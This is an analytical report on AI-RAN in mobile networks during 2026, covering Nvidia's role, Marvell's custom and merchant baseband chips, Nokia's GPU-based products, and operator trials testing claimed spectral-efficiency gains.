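Radio networks are a small market by Nvidia's standards. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% in fiscal 2026 to $215.9 billion. That increase of about $85 billion was more than twice the $35 billion that Omdia gave for the entire RAN market in 2024. Most RAN spending goes on things Nvidia doesn't make, such as antennas and radios. If baseband chips made up a tenth of the spending (a share invented for illustration) and Nvidia won every sale, it would gain $3.5 billion, less than 2% of its fiscal 2026 revenue.

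This is a good reason to doubt that radio sales alone drove the deal, but a weaker reason to doubt Nvidia's influence on the industry, because sums that are small for Nvidia can be large for its partners. Its $1 billion helped change the direction of Nokia's radio business, and Marvell's carrier revenue in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 was only $436 million. The difference in size also creates a risk for operators. They keep base stations for a decade or so, and Nvidia could lose interest in radio long before then because it earns so little of its revenue there.

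Nvidia kept up its interest through 2026. Early in the year it joined BT, Cisco, Deutsche Telekom and others in a pledge to build 6G on open, AI-based platforms. *Nvidia boasts greater AI-RAN and AI factory traction with telcos* (Le Maistre, 2026) listed many projects with operators and vendors in October. *Bullish Nvidia proclaims AI-RAN work with Nokia as EMEA telcos pile in* (Blackman, 2026) named T-Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Elisa and BT, along with nine operators in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that were working on AI computing in their network buildings. These lists are good evidence that operators pay attention to Nvidia, but they don't separate trials from purchases. Ericsson also supported the 6G pledge but kept its own silicon.

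### The August report from China

In August 2026 the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported that Nvidia was urgently looking for Chinese manufacturers to develop 6G AI-RAN base stations for sale abroad, and wanted them in trial networks in 2027 or 2028. 华尔街见闻 reprinted the article in full in *英伟达急寻中国AI基站供应商，明后年启动端侧算力组网*. Jiemian named Jiaxian Communications of Shenzhen as one of the partners. An unnamed person there described a joint working group with more than ten Nvidia staff, and expected a prototype by the end of the year. Jiaxian would buy Nvidia's GPUs, develop the base stations with CUDA and sell them overseas, and Nvidia would not make them itself.

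The story had some logic. The article cited an estimate that China makes 60–70% of 5G base stations, and Huawei and ZTE have their own chips, which leaves few independent companies for Nvidia to work with. English-language outlets soon picked it up. TechNode's *Nvidia Reportedly Seeks a Chinese Partner to Develop AI-Powered 6G Base Stations* (2026) warned that the claim had not been publicly confirmed. Li (2026), in *Nvidia seeks China AI-RAN partners to bring GPU computing into 6G networks*, attributed the claim to Chinese media on the morning of 7 August.

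Nvidia denied the report the same day. A spokesperson told the Chinese newspaper The Paper that it was baseless and misdescribed Nvidia's activities in the region, according to 东方财富网's *加速进入电信运营商市场 寻找中国基站厂商合作？英伟达否认* (2026). The evening before, Tongyu Communication, a listed company that planned to buy about 25% of Jiaxian, had also issued a correction, stating that Jiaxian had no development agreement of any kind with Nvidia and was working with the publicly available CUDA Aerial.

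The denials are more credible than the original report. Both companies made them on the record, while Jiemian relied on unnamed people, including one at a company whose owners were selling a stake or issuing new shares. Tongyu's share price had risen by the daily limit on three of the previous four trading days, so investors had a strong reason to want the story to be true. The price Tongyu was paying is also low for a company with the sales Jiemian projected. Jiemian estimated that Jiaxian could sell about a million base stations over the 6G era, worth some 200 billion yuan, but Tongyu was paying 300 million yuan for a quarter of Jiaxian, which values the whole company at about 1.2 billion.

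The report therefore shouldn't count as evidence that Nvidia was recruiting Chinese manufacturers. However, Jiemian's source and Tongyu agreed that Jiaxian was developing a base station with Nvidia's software. If they are right, Nvidia can gain a potential GPU customer without a contract, an investment or even much contact. As a small manufacturer, Jiaxian would also find it expensive to leave CUDA later.

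### The November agreement with SK Telecom

On 9 November 2026 Nvidia signed a memorandum of understanding in Seoul with SK Telecom, a South Korean mobile operator, and Rebellions, a Korean start-up that designs AI processors. This agreement is not disputed, unlike the China report. NVIDIA (2026) announced that Rebellions would use NVLink Fusion to connect its next processor, the Rebel R200, to Nvidia's platform and build it into Nvidia-designed racks. SK Telecom plans to run the systems in its AI data centre. The Korea Times reported that South Korea's science ministry supports the project and hopes it will help local chip companies sell abroad (*Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI*, 2026).

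SK Telecom wants to sell what it calls "sovereign tokens". Customers would send requests to AI models over the internet and pay for the output, without buying chips or running a data centre. Chung Suk-geun, the operator's chief technology officer, said Korean AI services still relied heavily on servers abroad, according to *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)* (안, 박 and 권, 2026).

This is very close to what Le Maistre described in March. An operator and a government wanted to depend less on foreign technology, and Nvidia offered them a way to use a Korean processor within Nvidia's link and rack design. Park Sung-hyun, who runs Rebellions, acknowledged the trade-off. He said that matching Nvidia's links, switches and racks would take three to four years and an enormous amount of capital, and that sovereign AI didn't require Korea to make every part itself. But he was comparing Nvidia's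 technology with building everything from scratch, not with UALink, so his estimate doesn't show that Rebellions had no other choice.

The agreement is also an early step, a memorandum rather than an order. Rebellions had not disclosed the R200's specifications, according to *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion MOU* (de Looper, 2026). Nobody outside the project can yet judge how much work the Korean chip will take from Nvidia's GPUs. If it takes only a little, SK Telecom will have gained less independence than the word "sovereign" suggests.

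Marvell was not a signatory, so a chip designer can get its chips into Nvidia's racks without Marvell. The planned systems are for a data centre, and SK Telecom could run all of them without changing any base stations.

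## Marvell's place in AI-RAN after the deal, April to November 2026

In May 2026 Matt Murphy told analysts that Marvell would adapt its base-station chips to work with Nvidia's GPUs. The next public sign of Marvell's role came on 15 July, when Nokia, Marvell's largest radio customer, launched a range of AI-RAN products built around Nvidia's GPUs. Nokia (2026) added that "AI-accelerated merchant silicon from Marvell" would also support the option for existing base stations.

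Marvell can sell a merchant chip to any equipment maker, whereas its 2020 agreement with Nokia was for custom chips.

### From custom to merchant silicon

Marvell already had a chip it could sell this way. In *Marvell Adds Fusion Models to Octeon 10*, Byrne described OCTEON 10 Fusion as the only merchant chip to combine a base station's main processing functions for macrocells, the large cells that provide most outdoor coverage. Earlier Fusion chips went into baseband cards, but this one also suits some radio units because it connects directly to the component that converts between digital data and radio signals.

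Marvell had also tried to make its chips usable by companies with less radio experience. Converge Digest reported that, for an earlier generation of chips, Marvell offered equipment makers, contract manufacturers and operators a hardware design for a radio unit, with basic beamforming software.

A merchant chip removes customer-specific design costs. The shared design costs may be somewhat higher, and each chip may cost more to make, because the design includes circuits that some buyers don't use.

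Suppose that a custom platform costs $100 million to design, plus $50 million for each customer's own features, and that each chip costs $200 to make. A merchant design costs $120 million, and each chip costs $230 to make. One equipment maker needs 400,000 chips and another needs 100,000. With these invented numbers, the average cost per chip is:

| | Larger buyer | Smaller buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Custom versions on a shared platform | $525 | $900 |
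| One merchant chip | $470 | $470 |

The smaller buyer gains far more than the larger one. If the smaller buyer leaves anyway, the merchant chip's cost rises to $530, so Marvell would still depend on both customers. But a new customer could replace the lost one without a new chip design.

A company that needed two million chips would do better to design its own, since a $150 million design would add only $75 per chip to the $200 manufacturing cost. This helps explain why Ericsson keeps its custom silicon. In October, Ericsson executive Per Narvinger defended that choice and cited gains of 10% in spectral efficiency, but left open a later move to GPUs (Blackman, 2026, *Ready AI-RAN value in custom ASICs, says Ericsson*).

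An equipment maker that buys a merchant chip gives up some control in return for the lower cost. It can build its own algorithms into a custom chip that no rival can buy. With a merchant chip, Marvell decides which functions to include and when to replace it, and Samsung can buy the same part as Nokia. The equipment maker then has to compete mainly through its software and radios. Nokia may mind this less than it did in 2020, because it now plans to sell its AI-RAN software by subscription.

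Marvell takes on more risk with a merchant chip because it would normally have to fund the chip itself, without a customer's advance payments, and would lose the money if too few customers bought it.

There are also few possible customers. Vendors outside the five largest had about 5% of the RAN market in 2023, which is about $1.75 billion a year at the market's 2024 size. If baseband chips made up a tenth of that (an invented share) and Marvell supplied all of them, its revenue from them would be about $175 million a year. A merchant chip therefore probably still needs Nokia or Samsung as a customer.

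Samsung is the less promising of the two because it is moving to standard processors. It still uses chips developed with Marvell mainly for dense sites with demanding traffic, according to IEEE Techblog. It is also developing optical components for AI chips and radio equipment at its own foundry, with mass production planned for 2028.

### What Nokia's software layer can hide

Nokia's hardware abstraction layer, a software layer for switching between chips, lets it use a Marvell chip and a GPU in the same product range. Nokia calls the radio software above this layer anyRAN.

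An abstraction layer separates the operations the radio software needs from the way a particular chip performs them. The software might request the decoding of a set of blocks, specifying the error-correction settings and a deadline. Each chip has its own driver, which translates the request into that chip's instructions. If Nokia changes the chip, it replaces the driver and keeps the software above it.

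This works well for Layer 2 and above. The scheduler, which decides when each phone transmits, can run on almost any general-purpose processor once Nokia has compiled and tested it. Layer 1 is harder because the best way to divide the work depends on the chip.

Software for a GPU should collect work into large batches, because starting each task takes time. 5G's main error-correction code works on blocks of at most 8,448 bits, so a slot with 700,000 bits of data contains 83 blocks. Suppose that starting a task on a GPU takes 5 microseconds. Starting 83 tasks one after another would take 415 microseconds, most of a half-millisecond slot, not counting the decoding. Starting one task for all 83 blocks would take 5 microseconds.

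A chip with dedicated circuits and signal processors can process the signal in pieces smaller than a slot. A half-millisecond slot has 14 symbol periods of about 36 microseconds each, and the chip can start the Fourier transform or equalise part of the signal before the whole slot has arrived. If the software above it waits for a full slot because that suits a GPU, the chip loses much of this head start. An interface that suits both chips has to support both ways of working, and Nokia then has to maintain them.

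The two chips also do arithmetic differently. Signal processors often store values as 16-bit whole numbers, while GPUs commonly use floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range. Their rounding errors differ, so a weak signal from the edge of a cell may decode on one chip and fail on the other. Both chips can meet the 5G standard, but Nokia has to test each with its own radios and frequency bands.

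The boundary between Layers 1 and 2 is the easiest place for a common interface, because a message there describes the coming slot and each chip can then do the work in its own way. Aerial already takes instructions from Layer 2 in this form. But with the interface there, Nokia would need a separate version of all its Layer 1 code, which is its most demanding, for each kind of chip. Nokia did not say in its July announcement where its own boundary lies.

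In the same announcement, Jensen Huang said Nvidia and Nokia were "bringing NVIDIA CUDA and AI into the baseband". Any CUDA code would have to be rewritten for a Marvell chip, so Nokia's promise of common software is most believable for the upper layers. In Layer 1, common software more likely means shared algorithms and test cases than identical code.

AI features complicate this. Nokia can train a neural network once and run it on several chips, but a model that finishes in time on a GPU may be too large for the AI engine in a Marvell chip. Nokia would then have to shrink the model, accept a smaller gain or leave the feature out. Two operators paying for the same software subscription could get different radio performance.

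An operator could check this by running the same release on both chips at sites with matching radio units and traffic. If the Marvell version received new features much later or missed more deadlines, the operator would know it had less freedom to choose between the chips than it might expect from their common software.

### Nokia's three hardware options

Nokia offered three ways to install the new platform, all with Nvidia GPUs:

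| Option | What the operator installs | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| AirScale capacity plug-in unit | A GPU card in an existing Nokia base station | Adding capacity while keeping the installed equipment |
| AI-RAN node | A separate GPU baseband unit | Working alone, in a cluster, or with AirScale equipment as one logical base station |
| AI-RAN server | A standard server with a GPU, from one of Nokia's partners | Cloud RAN, Nokia's term for its virtualised RAN |

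The standalone node was new, but Nokia had already planned the card and the server when it took Nvidia's investment. It still expected pilot deployments at the end of 2026 and commercial availability in 2027. Nokia also promised large increases in spectral efficiency by 2028, but those depend on its software as well as the chip.

Nokia mentioned Marvell only under the first option, the upgrade for existing base stations. It wrote that Marvell's chips also support "this approach", without naming a chip or describing what it would do. The sentence allows at least three readings:

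- Nokia could offer a second card with a Marvell chip in place of the GPU. An operator could then choose between the two suppliers.
- A Marvell chip could sit beside the GPU and take some of the radio or packet work. This would fit Murphy's statement that OCTEON processors would work directly with Nvidia's GPUs.
- Nokia could mean the Marvell chips already in AirScale base stations, which would go on working after the operator adds a GPU card.

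The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right. The first seems the most natural, because Nokia wrote that Marvell's silicon "also" supports the approach and presented Marvell as part of a wider range of suppliers. But Nokia counted three new baseband platforms, all with Nvidia GPUs, and did not list a Marvell card as a fourth.

The chip could plausibly be OCTEON 10 Fusion. It has an AI engine, and Nokia was already working with it, according to IEEE ComSoc (2026). It could also be a newer chip that Marvell had not yet announced. If the GPU does all of Layer 1, an ordinary OCTEON without signal-processing circuits could still be useful because, as Byrne noted, those chips can run Layers 2 and 3 and handle network traffic. Marvell would then keep a place in the base station but lose the most specialised part of its work there.

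Nokia's plan also affects Marvell's radio-unit chips. The GPU products will work with Nokia's existing radio units and with other companies' units that follow the Open RAN specifications. An operator can therefore replace the baseband without replacing the radios, so Marvell's chips already on the masts can stay in use. When the operator next buys radios, though, it can more easily choose a supplier that doesn't use Marvell.

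The software subscription could reduce chip sales in the longer term. Nokia told operators they would get new features without waiting for the next hardware upgrade. An operator with a million base stations would buy 125,000 baseband units a year if it replaced the hardware every eight years, but about 83,000 if software updates let it wait twelve. Nvidia would face the same problem after its first wave of GPU sales, but Marvell might face it without a similar wave first.

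Nokia also promised a lower total cost "at no hardware premium". It gave no price for the GPU card or for a Marvell-based alternative, so operators can't yet tell whether the GPU matches Marvell's chips on cost. The comparison would have to include electricity, since a card that is cheaper to buy can cost more over ten years if it uses much more power.

### What remains of ReefShark

Nokia did not mention ReefShark in the July announcement, which shows where it wanted to direct customers' attention but not that it had abandoned the chips. The ReefShark brand also covers transport and radio-unit chips, which a GPU in the distributed unit doesn't replace.

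IEEE Techblog reports that contracts tie Nokia to Marvell until the mid-2030s, but they don't necessarily mean there will be another generation of custom chips. If Nokia sells a base station in 2027 and an operator keeps it for ten years, Nokia needs spare parts and technical support until 2037. Nokia could stop paying for ReefShark successors and still have good reasons to buy from Marvell for most of that time.

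Nokia could also keep buying existing custom ReefShark chips, use a merchant Marvell chip for operators that don't want a GPU, and spend its new development money on GPU software. This combination seems to fit the July announcement best. Nokia would avoid paying for another custom baseband design and would have an alternative if Nvidia raised its prices or the GPU used too much power.

The arrangement would be less secure for Marvell than the old one. A custom chip ties Nokia to Marvell through years of joint design work, whereas Nokia could buy a merchant chip for one product and not for the next. Marvell's best protection may be the radio code Nokia has already written for Marvell's chips, because Nokia can keep using it at little extra cost if the new chip is similar enough to the old one.

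A new OCTEON Fusion design or a Nokia order for a new custom chip would be good evidence that Marvell's baseband business has a future beyond existing equipment. By the end of November 2026, neither company had announced one in its Nokia or Nvidia partnership releases.

### The rumour of an Nvidia radio-unit chip

In June 2026, reports circulated that Nvidia was considering a purpose-built Layer 1 chip for 6G radio units, which Aerial doesn't cover. Nvidia denied the reports. ABI Research treated them as a rumour and didn't expect Nvidia to make such a chip. Its analysts still thought the idea had a technical basis, because GPUs use too much energy and produce too much heat for the most demanding massive MIMO processing.

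The objection is stronger for radio units than for the baseband. In SoftBank's outdoor trial in California, GPUs handled all of Layer 1 for 16 streams. A distributed unit can sit in a building with power and cooling, but a radio unit hangs on a mast and usually has no fan.

Beamforming shows how quickly the work grows. To send $L$ streams through $A$ antennas, the radio unit computes a separate weighted sum for each antenna:

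$$z_a = \sum_{s=1}^{L} w_{a,s}\,x_s, \qquad a = 1, \dots, A.$$

Here $x_s$ is the value for stream $s$ on one subcarrier in one symbol period, and $w_{a,s}$ is the weight that sets its size and angle at antenna $a$. This takes $A \times L$ multiplications, each followed by an addition. A 100 MHz carrier has about 92 million such subcarrier positions a second, so a radio with 64 antennas and 16 streams needs

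$$92 \text{ million} \times 64 \times 16 \approx 94 \text{ billion}$$

multiply-adds a second if every slot is full. The numbers are complex, and one complex multiply-add takes four ordinary ones, so the total in ordinary arithmetic is about 376 billion. Larger radios need far more:

| Radio, with a 100 MHz carrier | Antennas | Streams | Complex multiply-adds per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell's reference design, as Converge Digest described it | 32 | 8 | 23 billion |
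| Large 5G radio | 64 | 16 | 94 billion |
| Possible 6G radio | 1,024 | 16 | 1.5 trillion |
| The same radio with more users at once | 1,024 | 64 | 6 trillion |

A wider carrier would increase these numbers again, but designers can reduce them by grouping antennas. If analogue circuits steer groups of four antennas together, a 1,024-antenna radio has 256 digital signals to calculate, and the load for 16 streams falls from 1.5 trillion to about 376 billion complex multiply-adds. The radio then has less freedom to shape separate beams for different users.

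A large GPU has enough raw computing power for 1.5 trillion complex multiply-adds a second, but energy is the harder problem. Suppose a fixed circuit uses 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) for an ordinary multiply-add and a GPU uses 10. For 64 antennas and 16 streams, the fixed circuit would use about 0.4 watts and the GPU about 4. For 1,024 antennas, they would use 6 and 60 watts. These invented figures leave out the energy for moving data, which can be larger than that for the arithmetic, but they still show why a purpose-built chip becomes more attractive as the number of antennas grows.

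Nvidia can't easily move beamforming to a GPU in the distributed unit. With the 7.2 split, the fronthaul carries 16 streams, or about 47 gigabits a second without compression, whether the radio has 64 antennas or 1,024. If the distributed unit calculated the beams, it would have to send a separate signal for each antenna, which would take 188 gigabits a second for 64 antennas and 3 terabits for 1,024. Beamforming is therefore better done near the antennas, where Marvell already sells chips.

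ABI Research also had business objections. Nvidia prefers platforms that customers can program, and a single-purpose chip would depart from that. Nvidia would also need Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung to design a radio around the chip. ABI Research thought they would resist, because controlling their own silicon supports the most profitable part of their mobile network businesses.

This is a good argument for Ericsson but a weaker one for Nokia, which has already agreed to build its new baseband around Nvidia's processors. However, Nokia may want to keep the radio unit as a product that competitors can't copy, because it has given up so much control in the baseband.

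If the idea did develop, ABI Research thought the most likely form was a semi-custom chip that combined Marvell's radio and signal-processing expertise with Nvidia's computing platform. Marvell could supply the beamforming circuits and the connection to the radio components, while Nvidia supplied programmable processors for AI features. The companies already plan a similar combination of Marvell's custom designs and Nvidia's technology in data centres.

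ABI Research based this on the companies' skills and their March partnership, and cited no plan from either company. It also tied any such chip to 6G's long timetable. In May, Murphy had spoken of base-station processors that work with GPUs, but his remarks don't confirm the rumour because a radio-unit chip is a different product.

Marvell could benefit financially from supplying a semi-custom chip to Nvidia if Nvidia paid for some of the design. But that chip could compete with the custom radio-unit chips Marvell makes for Nokia. ABI Research advised operators to expect custom chips to remain the most practical choice for radio units into 6G.

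### Telecom in Marvell's results

Marvell has reported three quarters since the deal, with carrier sales still inside the broader "communications and other" category.

The first two quarters below come from Marvell (2026), and the third from 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026).

| Quarter ended | Communications and other | Change from a year earlier | Share of Marvell's revenue |
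|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2026 | $585.1 million | +29% | 24% |
| 1 August 2026 | $567.8 million | +10% | 21% |
| 31 October 2026 | $505 million | −9% | 16% |

In August the category slightly exceeded the $562.4 million that analysts had expected, according to Futurum Group's *Marvell Q2 FY 2027*. In the October quarter it fell 9% from a year earlier. Marvell's sale of its automotive networking business in August 2025 can explain only a small part of that fall, because Marvell owned the business for less than two weeks of the October 2025 quarter.

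The fall may have little to do with base stations. A year earlier, carrier sales were $167.8 million, about 30% of the category. If carrier sales accounted for the whole decline of roughly $50 million, they fell by about 30%. But they could also have grown while sales of consumer or office products fell. The published figures fit both possibilities, so they can't show whether the Nvidia partnership helped or hurt Marvell's telecom business.

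The figures show that AI-RAN had not yet produced enough revenue to lift the category, which is unsurprising because Nokia's new products won't go on sale until 2027. They also make Marvell's May forecast of about 10% growth for the category over the fiscal year look difficult to reach. Marvell would need about $650 million from the category in the final quarter, more than in any of the first three.

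Data centres brought in $2.65 billion in the October quarter, 75% more than a year before. When Marvell (2026) raised its revenue forecasts in May, Murphy credited optical links, network switches and custom AI processors, all for data centres. His published comments with the August and December results also focused on data centres. Investors had similar priorities. Reuters' *Marvell forecasts quarterly revenue largely above estimates* (2026) reported that Marvell's shares had risen 80% in 2026 by 1 December because of expected AI demand.

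Marvell's largest new commitment was also outside radio. On 1 November it agreed to buy Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical components, for Marvell shares, and it hopes to complete the purchase by the end of 2027. Nvidia had also invested $2 billion in Lumentum. If Nvidia keeps that stake and receives Marvell shares for it, its ownership of Marvell will grow without any new agreement on radio.

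Marvell can afford another baseband chip. It spent $741.1 million on research and development in the August quarter. At that rate, a hypothetical $150 million design would take about 5% of a year's R&D spending, or less per year if Marvell spread the cost over several years. It is less clear whether the chip would earn enough to justify the engineers' time. Marvell expects $3.9 billion of revenue in the quarter that ends around January 2027. At that pace, a successful radio chip with sales of $300 million a year would add only about 2% to annual revenue.

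## What trials and operators showed, autumn 2026

Nokia's main argument for moving from Marvell's chips to GPUs is better spectral efficiency, meaning more data carried per unit of radio spectrum. When Nokia launched its AI-RAN range in July 2026, it claimed that the platform had already improved spectral efficiency by more than 20%, and it promised 50% by 2027 and more than 100% by 2028. A 100% gain would let an operator with a full network carry twice as much data on the spectrum it already has. By the end of November, trial results supported only the 20% figure, and the clearest result came from a site that apparently had no GPU.

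### Where Nokia's numbers come from

Nokia's July figures came from internal tests under controlled conditions and from its product roadmap, according to TelecomTV's *Nokia spruces up its AI-RAN pitch with spectral efficiency claims*. The 20% gain was therefore a test result, while the 50% and 100% were targets. Nokia credited the gain to its own software combined with Nvidia's GPUs but did not specify which AI features produced it.

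In September, Daws (2026) reported in *Nokia AI-RAN trials yield 20% spectral efficiency gain* that trials in several operators' networks had confirmed a 20% gain over "standard radio configurations". That baseline could mean a carefully tuned commercial network or a vendor's default settings, which are much easier to beat. Fierce Network's *Nokia AI-RAN claims are ambitious but analysts are skeptical* reported that Joe Madden of the research firm Mobile Experts wanted field data from "a highly optimized network".

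Madden did think better multi-user pairing, one of Nokia's ideas, could produce large gains. Pairing means choosing which phones a massive MIMO cell serves at the same time on the same frequencies. The best groups contain phones in clearly different directions, so their beams barely interfere. If a cell has 40 active phones and can serve eight at once, there are about 77 million possible groups, and the scheduler has half a millisecond to choose one. Conventional software takes shortcuts, and a trained model might choose better groups.

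Suppose that a cell sends four streams at once on average, and better pairing raises this to six. The streams share the same transmitter power and interfere more, so each carries 20% less data. The cell's total then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{6 \times 0.8}{4} = 1.2,$$

which is a 20% gain. To double the total, the cell would need ten streams with the same 20% loss on each, but the loss normally grows as the cell adds streams. The step from 20% to 100% is therefore much harder than the first 20%.

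Pairing also needs many active phones in the same cell. Nokia told analysts that dense, heavily loaded cells would benefit most, according to Mike Thelander of Signals Research Group. The average gain across a network should therefore be smaller than the gain at a busy site. Woojune Kim, who runs Samsung's network business, had made a similar point earlier in the year. Samsung's test platform had shown radio improvements from GPUs, but Kim was "not quite sure it's enough". He could imagine a GPU at a stadium but was doubtful about one in a suburb where 500 people pass in a day, according to a Light Reading interview quoted on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog.

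Even a real gain is temporary, because traffic keeps growing. If a full cell gains a fraction $G$ in capacity and traffic grows by a fraction $g$ each year, the cell is full again after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1+G)}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years.}$$

With 15% annual growth, a 20% gain lasts about 16 months, a 50% gain almost three years and a 100% gain about five years. A paper on Nokia's website gives a range of 15 to 29 months for a one-time gain at a full site, which at this growth rate corresponds to gains of roughly 20% to 40%. Even a 20% gain postpones an upgrade, and a 100% gain could delay one at a busy site into the 2030s. That explains why operators are willing to test the platform even if they doubt the larger numbers.

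### The GPU trials

In October, T-Mobile US used Nokia equipment at a site in Bellevue, Washington, to make what Nvidia called the world's first live AI-RAN call. Elisa's test was the first such field call in Europe and ran AI image analysis alongside voice and mobile data, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia updates on AI-RAN telco projects at Berlin event*.

The Bellevue call was a more demanding test than those at T-Mobile's test centre in the spring, because a commercial network has interference from neighbouring cells and less predictable traffic. But a voice call needs only a few tens of kilobits a second, while a modern 5G cell can carry more than a gigabit a second, so a completed call is good evidence that the software works but almost none about spectral efficiency.

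The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog listed nine operators with live trials under way or planned for 2026 and 2027. The list gives no data rate, baseline or power figure for the T-Mobile and Elisa calls.

| Operator | Software and chips | Stage in November 2026 | Reported radio result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile US | Nokia software on Nvidia GPUs | Live call in October | A completed call |
| Elisa (Finland) | Nokia software on Nvidia GPUs | Field call in October | A completed call, with AI work alongside |
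| Virgin Media O2 (UK) | Nokia software, reportedly on existing Nokia–Marvell chips | Live trial at one London site in October | About 20% better spectral efficiency |
| Verizon (US) | Ericsson automation software | Field tests done, nationwide rollout starting | Up to 8.9% more downlink and 8% more uplink throughput |
| VodafoneThree (UK) | Nokia software on Nvidia GPUs | Laboratory tests, then selected sites | Live trial still to come |
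| BT (UK) | Nokia software on Nvidia GPUs | Live trial planned for 2027 | Live trial still to come |
| Deutsche Telekom (Germany) | Nokia software on Nvidia GPUs | Laboratory tests, live trial planned for 2027 | Live trial still to come |
| Orange (France) | Nokia software on Nvidia GPUs | Phased tests through 2027 | Consistent live gains still to come |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Nokia software on ARC-Pro | Live trial planned for 2027 | Live trial still to come |

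VodafoneThree plans to test Nokia's software on Nvidia's Aerial computer in a controlled laboratory and then at selected sites, according to Telecompaper's *VodafoneThree plans AI-RAN trials with Nokia, Nvidia*. It wants to learn whether AI can improve reliability, capacity and spectrum use. It also hopes to sell better connections, such as its SuperMobile service, at a premium, as RF Globalnet's *VodafoneThree And Nokia To Trial AI-RAN In UK Mobile Networks* reported. The order of the tests is sensible because a laboratory can replay identical radio conditions on two systems, which a live network can't do, but testing with real customers requires live sites.

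BT will use the same combination of Nokia software and Nvidia hardware on its EE network in Birmingham, according to Telecompaper's *BT plans live trial of AI-RAN on EE network in 2027*. Deutsche Telekom plans a narrower test of AI for uplink channel estimation. This may be more informative because it covers a single task with a well-understood conventional method to compare against, so engineers will be able to attribute any uplink improvement to that feature.

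Blackman (2026) reported in *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* that Orange was already preparing for live tests in September. The operator accepted Nokia's basic premise that AI in the baseband can increase capacity, but wanted to see consistent gains in a live network first, according to de Looper (2026) in *Nokia's 2x spectral efficiency bet meets Orange reality*. Orange is right to ask for consistency because operators plan investments around the capacity they can count on at busy hours, so a dependable 15% gain may be worth more to them than an occasional 50%.

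VodafoneThree announced its trials on 18 November. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month after reports about personal conduct. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Orange, Vodafone, Nvidia* (2026), published the same day as the trial announcement, referred to Nvidia's "former CEO" and predicted that the company would keep growing. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. His absence was too short to show how much the telecom work depends on him, but it didn't prevent a new trial with Nokia.

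### Virgin Media O2's 20%

On 26 October, the British operator Virgin Media O2 announced that it had finished testing an AI feature from Nokia at a site in Paddington, one of London's busiest transport hubs. This is the trial most directly relevant to Marvell, although it did not involve Nvidia. The feature predicts demand and radio conditions and adjusts how the site uses its spectrum. O2 said it improved spectral efficiency by about 20% and produced "significant throughput gains" at busy times, with no loss of reliability (Jackson, 2026, *O2 UK trial Nokia's AI-powered radio access network*).

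Daws (2026) reports in *O2 and Nokia deploy AI-RAN on live 5G network* that the feature ran on the commercial 5G network and served customers throughout. This makes the trial a better test of performance than a single call. But Jackson gives no baseline or duration, and Paddington is a favourable place to look for a gain because it has crowds of users and is one of O2's "Giga Sites", which have massive MIMO on two frequency bands.

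Duration matters because a site's spectral efficiency changes from day to day with the weather, the crowd and where people stand. Suppose that it typically varies by 10% between days, and that O2 compared $n$ days with the feature on against $n$ days with it off. The uncertainty in the measured gain is about

$$10\% \times \sqrt{2/n}.$$

With the feature on for two days and off for two days, the uncertainty is 10 percentage points, so a measured 20% could easily be 10% or 30%. With two weeks of each, the uncertainty falls to about 4 points. An operator could reduce it further by switching the feature on and off every hour, so that both settings are tested with similar crowds.

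The blog's survey of chips for AI-RAN reported that the O2 trial ran on existing custom silicon from Nokia and Marvell. The author used Google's Gemini to research that article, and O2 did not name the chips in its announcement, as Jackson reported it. Confirmation from Nokia would therefore be welcome. The claim is still plausible because O2 was testing a feature at a site already in commercial service, and Nokia doesn't expect to sell its GPU card until 2027.

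If the claim is right, the same company has reported about the same gain on Marvell's chips as on Nvidia's, so the 20% can't be a reason to buy a GPU. It would also weaken the claim by Pallavi Mahajan, Nokia's technology chief, that custom silicon couldn't match the platform's improvement in performance and spectral efficiency, because custom silicon may have matched the part of that improvement Nokia has already shown.

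This doesn't prove that GPUs are unnecessary. Nokia may have used different features in the two cases, and their gains could combine. A 20% gain from better scheduling and a 20% gain from a better receiver would make 44%. Marvell's existing chips might have no room for the receiver, in which case the GPU would provide the additional gain. Nokia sells software for both chips, so it could test this by running all its features on each at the same site and listing which ones don't fit on Marvell's. However, it has little reason to publish a result that favours the older hardware.

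*Which AI-RAN investment makes sense for an operator?* (Nandlall, 2026) argued that software for installed equipment has the clearest near-term economics, and the O2 trial fits that view. O2 had more than 500 Giga Sites by July 2026 and could presumably extend the feature to many of them without new baseband hardware, if the sites' chips have enough capacity.

Better software helps Marvell by keeping its installed chips competitive for longer, but Nokia sells the software, and an operator that gets 20% more from its present equipment can wait longer before buying new chips. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog also reported that Nokia has stopped developing successors to the ReefShark chips it designed with Marvell. If the report is right, even several more results like O2's might come too late to lead to another generation of those chips.

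Ericsson's customers have reported smaller gains without GPUs. Verizon's gains came from a program that reshapes the coverage of massive MIMO antennas to match demand. The program runs outside the baseband, on an automation platform that works on timescales of a second or more, so it places no load on Layer 1. Verizon and Ericsson gave the figures as maximums and did not disclose the baseline, the length of the test or the number of sites. User throughput is also a different measure from spectral efficiency. The published figures are therefore not enough to conclude that Nokia's 20% is twice as good as Ericsson's 9% or 10%.

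### The case for other chips

VodafoneThree's parent, Vodafone Group, opened an AI-RAN laboratory in Málaga, Spain, on the day VodafoneThree announced its trials (Le Maistre, 2026, *VodafoneThree preps AI-RAN trials with Nokia, Nvidia*). The laboratory will compare Nvidia's GPUs with Intel's Xeon 6 processors and with custom telecom chips.

Vodafone's comparison will use SPEC benchmarks for general computing, MLPerf benchmarks for how fast a machine runs AI models, and measures from the AI-RAN Alliance, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Neither SPEC nor MLPerf measures a radio link. A GPU should do very well on MLPerf, but that wouldn't show that it decodes a weak signal better or meets more deadlines. The comparison will be most useful if Vodafone also publishes power use and cost for the same radio traffic. Kyriakos Exadaktylos, Vodafone's head of RAN evolution, is interested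 in the algorithms but has not approved commercial use of GPUs.

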